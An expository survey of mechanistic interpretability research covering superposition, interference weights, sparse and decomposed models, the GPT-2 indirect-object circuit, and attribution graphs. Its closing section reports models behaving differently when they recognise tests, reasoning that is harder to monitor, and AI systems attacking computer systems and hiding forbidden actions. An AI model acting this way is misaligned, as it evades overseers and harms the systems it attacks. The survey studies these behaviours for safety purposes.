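The network handles feature 1 well when that feature occurs alone. When features 1 and 3 occur together, it detects neither and outputs feature 2 instead, which is absent. Superposition is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each feature occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the others, features 1 and 3 occur together in only one text in 10,000.

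Superposition is different from polysemanticity. Suppose two neurons represent one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic, but the features' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

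The pentagon also shows why knowing the features is not enough to read the weights. An ideal network for this task would connect each feature only to itself. The other 20 of the 25 weights, which researchers call interference weights, are nonzero only because five directions can't all be at right angles in a plane. Some are −0.81, nearly as large in magnitude as the real weights, so a researcher can't identify them by size alone.

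Olah, Turner and Conerly trained a larger version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. This supports the view that interference weights are noise, but the researchers asked readers to treat the note as preliminary. In language models, nobody knows the ideal weights in advance, so researchers need another test.

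### A model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, a stream with 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on English text and code, and left out normalisation so that every path would be an exact product of matrices.

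They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to produce the same output while keeping most of its units at zero:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The list f contains 4,096 features, four times the number of neurons. Because few are active at once, each should be easier to interpret than a neuron. The transcoder's output is not exact, so the researchers added the error back at every position. The rewritten model therefore gives the same predictions as the original, but the weights in the tables do not account for this correction.

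Every connection in the rewritten model belongs to one of six families. An input is either one of 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions, so there are 5,120 possible inputs. W_E here includes the position patterns.

| Connection | Product | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | W_U W_E | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | W_enc W_E | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | W_U W_dec | 16.8 million |
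| Input to logit through a head | W_U W_OV W_E | 83.9 million (four heads) |
| Input to feature through a head | W_enc W_OV W_E | 83.9 million (four heads) |
| Input to input, for attention scores | W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | 104.9 million (four heads) |

The total is about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. Many of them could be interference, because they share the stream's 256 dimensions.

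### Measuring what a weight does

Turner and colleagues asked how much each weight changes the model's predictions and whether the change improves them. They called the size of the change the weight's effectiveness:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists how much the weight changes each logit, and Var_p is the variance of those changes, weighted by the model's probabilities p. This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula becomes

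½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is the activity of the source. Suppose the source is a token that makes up one in 1,000 of the text, so s is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.001 has an effectiveness of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.000026. The smaller weight is 13 times as effective because it affects a token that the model was seriously considering.

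Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when researchers remove the weight. For a weight to a logit, removal changes the loss at one position by

ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the correct token

ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) otherwise

With sw = 2 and p_j = 0.1, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.91 nats when token j comes next and lowers it by 0.09 when another token does. If those numbers were the same everywhere, the weight would lower the average loss if j came next more than 4.5% of the time.

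### Why "IN" raises "utions"

The paper's main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which ends in the tokens "IN" and "E". The model correctly predicts "E", although no path ranks it first. The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct path from the current token and position, "ely" on the attention path, and "ATION" on the MLP path. All three paths give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

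The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight doesn't reflect a rule about some unfamiliar word. Whenever it changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight persists because its effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Other paths lower the "utions" logit so much that the extra support rarely matters.

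Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised endings. This is strong evidence that some large weights in a trained model are interference. The example does not rely on the transcoder, because the connection goes directly from a token to a logit, and both have known meanings.

Large weights are sometimes helpful. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters and the Chinese full stop. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain near the top.

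Effectiveness can also reveal a mechanism that is easy to miss when looking only at the largest weights. One feature is active at line breaks in blocks of code, yet the direct weight from the line-break token is unremarkable. Spaces and similar tokens, where the feature is weak or inactive, have strongly negative weights. Turner and colleagues found that attention supplies roughly as much evidence of code at spaces as at line breaks, and the negative weights cancel it at spaces. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose attention contributes 5 and the feature needs a total of 3 to activate. A line break with a weight of 0 leaves the total at 5, so the feature activates, while a space with a weight of −4 reduces it to 1, which is too low.

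### How much the researchers could remove

Among 1,111 weights sampled across the six families, the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mixture of helpful and harmful. Training should produce this pattern, since it puts little pressure on weights that hardly affect the loss.

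Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Before any were removed, the model's loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for giving every token equal probability.

| Share removed | Increase in loss (nats) | Weights left | Compared with the original parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million | 63 times as many |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million | 34 times as many |
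| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million | 17 times as many |

Removing weights by size did much more damage. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the predictions became far worse. They concluded that the model is still dense in this basis, meaning that its computation depends on a very large number of connections between these tokens, positions and features.

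A better way of ranking weights would probably not change this. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Noise would make many useless weights look slightly helpful, but tens of percent of the sample still looked helpful after the researchers excluded weights whose effect they couldn't distinguish from zero. Keeping most of the total helpfulness might take far fewer weights, since the most helpful 2.4% of the sample supplied 90% of it. That would correspond to about 8 million weights in the full model. Finding them would require a compute-heavy measurement for every weight, and effects measured one at a time may not add up when researchers remove many weights together.

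Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units is the problem. Grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for example, might replace thousands of separate connections with a few simple rules. Some of their transcoder's features were also polysemantic, and the model's loss was still falling when they stopped training it, so a better transcoder or a fully trained model might give a sparser result. For now, the conclusion is similar to the one about the 2021 model. Researchers can say what each entry connects, but they have tens of millions of entries to read.

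### Training with sparse weights

Another approach is to prevent dense connections from forming during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates. The constraint also gives the stream a privileged basis, because rotating the axes would turn sparse matrices into dense ones.

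They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set loss when they replaced each part of the model outside it with that part's average activity. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance.

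One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes (neurons and single coordinates of other parts) and nine connecting weights. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's activation as its key and the second's as its value, so the last position retrieves the type of quote from the opening mark. A transformer can therefore match the quotation marks without a quote cell like an LSTM's.

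Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. A model decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the text so far. With two open brackets, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.04 over 50. The researchers expected the model to misjudge nesting in long lists, and it did, even when they restored everything outside the circuit. This is better evidence than a diagram because it tested the explanation on inputs outside the original task.

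Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two, but call those results preliminary.

The circuit search also has a problem. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and then found that parts of a pruned circuit can play different roles than they do in the full model. Some circuits also behaved very differently from the model on inputs only slightly unlike those used in the search. A search that rewards small size and good performance can combine the model's parts into a mechanism that the full model doesn't use, much as Chang and Bergen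 found masks that produce bigram predictions from layers of random weights. Size and task performance alone therefore can't establish that a circuit is real, though Drori's result doesn't show that every such circuit is false, since the bracket circuit passed a test on the full model.

### Splitting up the parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues, whose parameter decomposition the first section introduced, left the trained model as it was. They wrote each weight matrix as

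W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Here v_c is the direction that piece c reads, u_c is the direction it writes, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms that overlap.

For each position in a text, a second network estimates which pieces matter. The others must be removable in any combination, because two pieces can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to a logit and another adds −3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so the method has to treat both as important.

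The researchers allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 ever mattered, and an average position used 205. Raising the limit didn't increase the number in use, whereas larger transcoders tend to split their features into narrower ones. In the attention layer they examined, most of the query and key pieces had weights in every head, which is more evidence that single heads are often the wrong units.

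The pieces don't fully reproduce the model. Its normal loss was 2.71 nats, and all the pieces together gave 2.72, but keeping only those that mattered at each position gave 2.94 to 3.02, a loss the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The pieces also failed against a stronger search for damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance would not be desirable, but such a steep rise leaves some doubt about whether the "unimportant" pieces really are.

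The pieces gave a better loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active parts. They no longer consistently did better when the researchers trained both methods with the same objectives, although the transcoders were more prone to overfit whichever objective they were given. Turner and colleagues point out that parameter decomposition is also subject to interference, because pieces in different layers still pass information through the same stream.

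### Are neurons readable after all?

All these methods assume that ordinary neurons are poor units of analysis. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for this. In 2019, he and Olah had found the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

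He also retrained the network with design improvements that came after InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones. This is good evidence that limited space did not make the messy neurons in InceptionV1's last layer unavoidable, but it is weaker evidence about other networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more readable explanations than single neurons did. AlexNet may have similar design problems, but nobody has shown that.

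For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately, calling each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job grows during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what qualifies as a single job. Explaining a neuron through a chain of associations could also make many mixtures look like one job.

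In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the active experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, and could simulate the neuron well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

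The simulation result is more impressive than the detection result, because the detection test compared activating passages with random text, which is often easy to rule out. Both tests concentrate on strong activity. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they are strongly active, and they accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

Two other studies support the return to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace circuits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author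 of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" for both, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But they read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, so they could have missed concepts it doesn't capture.

The sceptics question how far these results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Explanations are most useful where behaviour is unexpected, so success on ordinary text may not be enough.

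inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need at each token to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. When they included an expert in Goodfire's model that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left intact, the share of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced it to 12%.

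These counts weaken the claim that neurons give a small description of a large model. But the neurons could still be readable, since a model could need 286,000 neurons that each have a clear function. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% figure.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges an assumption behind superposition, that each feature corresponds to a direction. Hewitt trained a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If the strength of a vector can change its meaning, a list of directions is an incomplete description of a model's features. But Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so the result doesn't show how often models use directions this way on their own.

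### Readable neurons and unreadable weights

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition in both places would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. She also notes that Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. This fits her view, although their pieces don't fully reproduce the model and may miss rare mechanisms.

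Her distinction explains how Cammarata could be right about neurons while the weights between them remain hard to read. The connection from "IN" to "utions" involves no neurons. It exists because 4,096 tokens share a 256-dimensional stream, and the same crowding would affect connections between perfectly readable neurons. Olah, Turner and Conerly say interference weights may be the main barrier to an account that covers every input. Anthropic's researchers had already avoided much of the problem by using attribution graphs, which trace only the connections a model uses on one prompt.

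## GPT-2 small and Claude 3.5 Haiku: circuits in complete models

Nobody can yet interpret all the weights of even a one-layer model with an MLP layer, so researchers who study complete models usually try to explain only how a model performs a single task or responds to a single prompt.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies one task in GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

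They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average lead was 3.56, and a lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80%, presumably because it compares the right name with the whole vocabulary, not just with the other name.

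### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the heads responsible by working backwards from the logits with a method they called path patching. It uses a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so the rule no longer gives an answer.

The researchers run the model on both versions and save the activity. They then rerun it on the original, but feed one head's output from the three-name version to a chosen target, such as the logits or a later head's queries. Other heads on the way to the target keep their original outputs, and everything after the target runs as usual. This isolates the connection between the head and the target, which ordinary ablation can't do. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" drops sharply, the connection matters.

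Path patching counts routes through MLP layers as direct, so its results can differ from direct logit attribution. In the invented model given "the cat sat", the head's own output raises the logit for "down" by 1.72, but its effect through the neuron lowers the logit by 2.89. If the replacement output were zero, path patching would treat these as one connection with an effect of −1.17.

### From the repeated name to the answer

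Three heads near the end of the model, which the researchers called name mover heads, did the most to raise the lead directly. At the final "to", these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The researchers suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this using the weights. They took the vector at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by W_U, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. For name mover heads, it was there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads do the opposite and lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is wrong.

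The name movers copy "Mary" because four earlier heads change their queries. Wang and colleagues called these heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred, and the position signal has the larger effect.

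The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so earlier heads must have stored that position at the second "John". Two of these attend from the second "John" to the first. Two more are induction heads, which attend to "went", the token after the first "John". An induction head would normally promote "went" as the next token, but in this circuit its output helps mark the position of the first "John".

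| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | record where "John" first occurred |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | record the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
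| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | take over if the name movers are missing |

To test the position signal, the researchers replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with their output on sentences where that signal was different. This reduced the lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

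This circuit contains all three kinds of composition. The induction heads use the output of earlier heads in their keys, the S-inhibition heads use it in their values, and the name movers use it in their queries. V-composition mattered little in the 2021 two-layer model, but here it carries the position signal that the answer depends on. This supports the 2021 guess that V-composition becomes more useful in larger models, though the evidence comes from only one task.

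The account covers only attention. Removing any single MLP layer except the first didn't stop the model from doing the task, but removing all the later ones together did. Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### Backup heads and three tests

When the researchers removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They suggested that GPT-2 learned this redundancy because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this. Such redundancy is a serious problem for ablation, because removing a component can activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use.

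The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues tested it in three ways, switching heads off by replacing each head's output with its average over three-name versions of the same template. This removes information about particular names but keeps the information that a name should come next.

The first test, faithfulness, measures how well the circuit does the task with everything outside it switched off. The circuit's lead was 3.10, 87% of the full model's 3.56.

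The second test, completeness, removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that they still perform alike. Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit with one copy looks faithful, but if the researchers remove that copy from both, the circuit fails while the model still works. The IOI circuit performed much like the full model when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit is therefore missing something important, and it is hard to tell what, because these sets mixed heads from several classes.

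The third test, minimality, requires every head to matter under some condition. For each of the 26 heads, the researchers found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing the head itself changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Yet it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. A higher faithfulness score is therefore poor evidence that one explanation is better than another.

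The circuit helped to predict an error. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. The model wrongly preferred "John" 23.4% of the time when a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted in the middle, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found this error without the circuit.

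### How much the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the IOI circuit with different methodological choices.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Switch off connections instead of whole heads | much higher |
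| Replace activity with that from one other sentence instead of an average | lower |
| Switch off unused connections or heads at every position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The test that removes specific connections at specific positions, which is the closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, had a median score well over 100%.

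Averaging the leads before computing the score can also give a different result from scoring each sentence and averaging the scores. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. The average leads are equal, so the score is 100%. Scoring the sentences separately gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The circuit matches the model on average, but often not on a particular sentence. The real scores varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

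Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name comes next. Zeros remove it, so a circuit tested with zeros must also include whatever makes the model output a name. They showed the same thing in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where one connection carried only position information, which is the same in every text. Replacing that connection's activity with activity from another text had no effect, while replacing it with zeros broke the model, so whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit depends on the test.

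This makes the 87% figure hard to interpret. The claims about what individual heads do are less affected, because they have separate support from the weights and from experiments that swapped one signal at a time.

### Smaller models and smaller parts

GPT-2's circuit is elaborate for such a simple rule. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task with six names and a fixed layout of two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the answer goes. A model with one attention layer and two heads solved it perfectly. The first head raises the scores of both names, and the second mainly raises the correct name's score and lowers the other's, so the two heads' contributions to the wrong name roughly cancel. With a single head, the model gave each of the two names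 a probability of about 0.5.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than necessary because those models learn many tasks at once. That may be true, but the symbolic task is also much easier. In an even simpler solution, one head would add 2 to the scores of both names in the first two positions, and the other would subtract 3 from the score of the name in the third. The correct name would then score 2, the repeated name −1 and absent names 0. GPT-2 can't rely on fixed positions because names can appear anywhere in ordinary text. The symbolic model was also trained on all 60 possible sequences, so it achieved perfect accuracy only on sequences it had already seen.

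Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked whether one head does only one job. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v_k, and writes another, u_k, with strength σ_k. The read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions. Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask that kept as few pieces as possible while preserving the model's predictions. On the IOI task, only a few pieces of each name mover mattered, and different pieces had distinct but overlapping functions.

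This agrees with evidence from Jermyn and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues that heads are often the wrong units. But Ahmad and colleagues could not interpret every direction, and their mask may have the same fault that Drori found in sparse circuits. Singular value decomposition also forces the directions to be orthogonal, though features in superposition need not be.

### Attribution graphs

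Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used much smaller units and explained one prompt at a time. They replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a_ℓ′

Here a_ℓ′ lists the activity of the features that read at layer ℓ′, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the output of the MLP at layer ℓ. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku.

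With the largest transcoder in place of its MLP layers, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of test cases. (The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or was at least 80% sure of.) For each prompt, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's error, as in the one-layer model, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. Each feature's input, before its threshold, is then a plain sum:

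h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}

The sum runs over every earlier source s, which can be a feature, a token embedding or an error term. The virtual weight w_{s→t} adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. In an attribution graph, each term a_s w_{s→t} is an arrow from s to t.

One published graph shows how the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym, and these activate features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there.

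Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for "Digital" has an activity of 4 and a head gives that position an attention weight of 0.5. The weight through the head's OV circuit to the "say D" feature is 3, and normalisation divides by 2. The arrow's value is then 4 × 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 3. If other arrows contribute 1 and −0.5, the total is 3.5, and the "say D" feature activates if its threshold is below 3.5.

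A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Automatic pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so the researchers group similar features to make a readable diagram.

The error terms make the rewritten model's output match the original model's, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They report that the changes generally matched the predictions in direction and rough size, with some deviations. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, says that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. It recommends them for exploration but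 not for analysing prompts in bulk.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint project in which researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, replicated and extended the method. Anthropic released a library for producing the graphs.

### Explaining where the heads attend

Because attention is frozen, the graph can't show how features affect where heads attend, which is a large gap. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because its main effect is on where heads attend. In the invented example, suppose another feature had raised the attention weight on "Digital" from 0.1 to 0.5. Without that feature, the arrow would be 0.6 instead of 3, but the graph wouldn't show that the feature caused the difference.

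In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries. An attribution graph for the same sentence could show "Mary" being copied to the final position, but it would miss this effect on the queries, and so most of the reason the model chose "Mary" over "John".

The QK circuit offers a way to fill the gap. If the stream at each position is a sum of feature directions d, with activity a_i at the current position and b_j at the source, the attention score expands into pairs:

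score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j)

This is the same expansion that separated Q- and K-composition in the two-layer model, with features in place of whole components. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., July 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the result to attribution graphs.

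With invented features for the IOI sentence, the scores from the final "to" might look like this:

| Feature at "to" | Feature at the source | Score for "Mary" | Score for first "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" (activity 1) | "name" (activity 3) | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 |
| "John is repeated" (activity 2) | "John" (activity 2) | 0 | 2 × 2 × (−1) = −4 |
| Total | | 3 | −1 |

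After softmax, "Mary" gets about 55 times as much attention as the first "John". The first pair explains why the head attends to names, but only the second explains which name gets the most attention.

About a hundred of Ameisen and colleagues' features are active at each position, so a single attention score would involve about 10,000 feature pairs. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) reduces this number by training separate transcoders for GPT-2's queries and keys. Each has only about 10 to 20 active features per token, so a score involves at most about 400 pairs. As with any substitute, the transcoders may reproduce the attention pattern without using the model's own mechanism.

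### Two teams change priorities

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Their co-authors include Conmy, who helped find the IOI circuit, and Chughtai, who helped show how unstable the circuit's score was.

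One reason was that near-complete explanations still seemed far out of reach, while the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding. Another was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it studied through much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately these networks reproduced a model's activity with few features, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. The team learned more from a more practical test, which checked whether classifiers built on the readable features held up better on unfamiliar data. It had expected that they would, but for the most part they didn't.

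Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal and trying the simplest methods first. In their main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activity, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They did not need a circuit for this, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) concludes that simple steering worked better than complex methods. Nanda went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

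Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team once aimed mainly to fully understand neural networks. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with descriptions of model cognition at other levels of detail. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

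Anthropic has newer tools for such work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activity vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods, which is important because the training doesn't directly require descriptions to be true.

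*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such a tool can't show which part of the activity produced an explanation, and that the model writing the explanation can make things up. More broadly, it argues that the pragmatic approach judges interpretability against methods that never look inside a model. The research that survives is then the research that beats those methods on a metric, which may not be the research that produces understanding. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued similarly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, so choosing projects by their expected impact may filter out the most important ones. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps.

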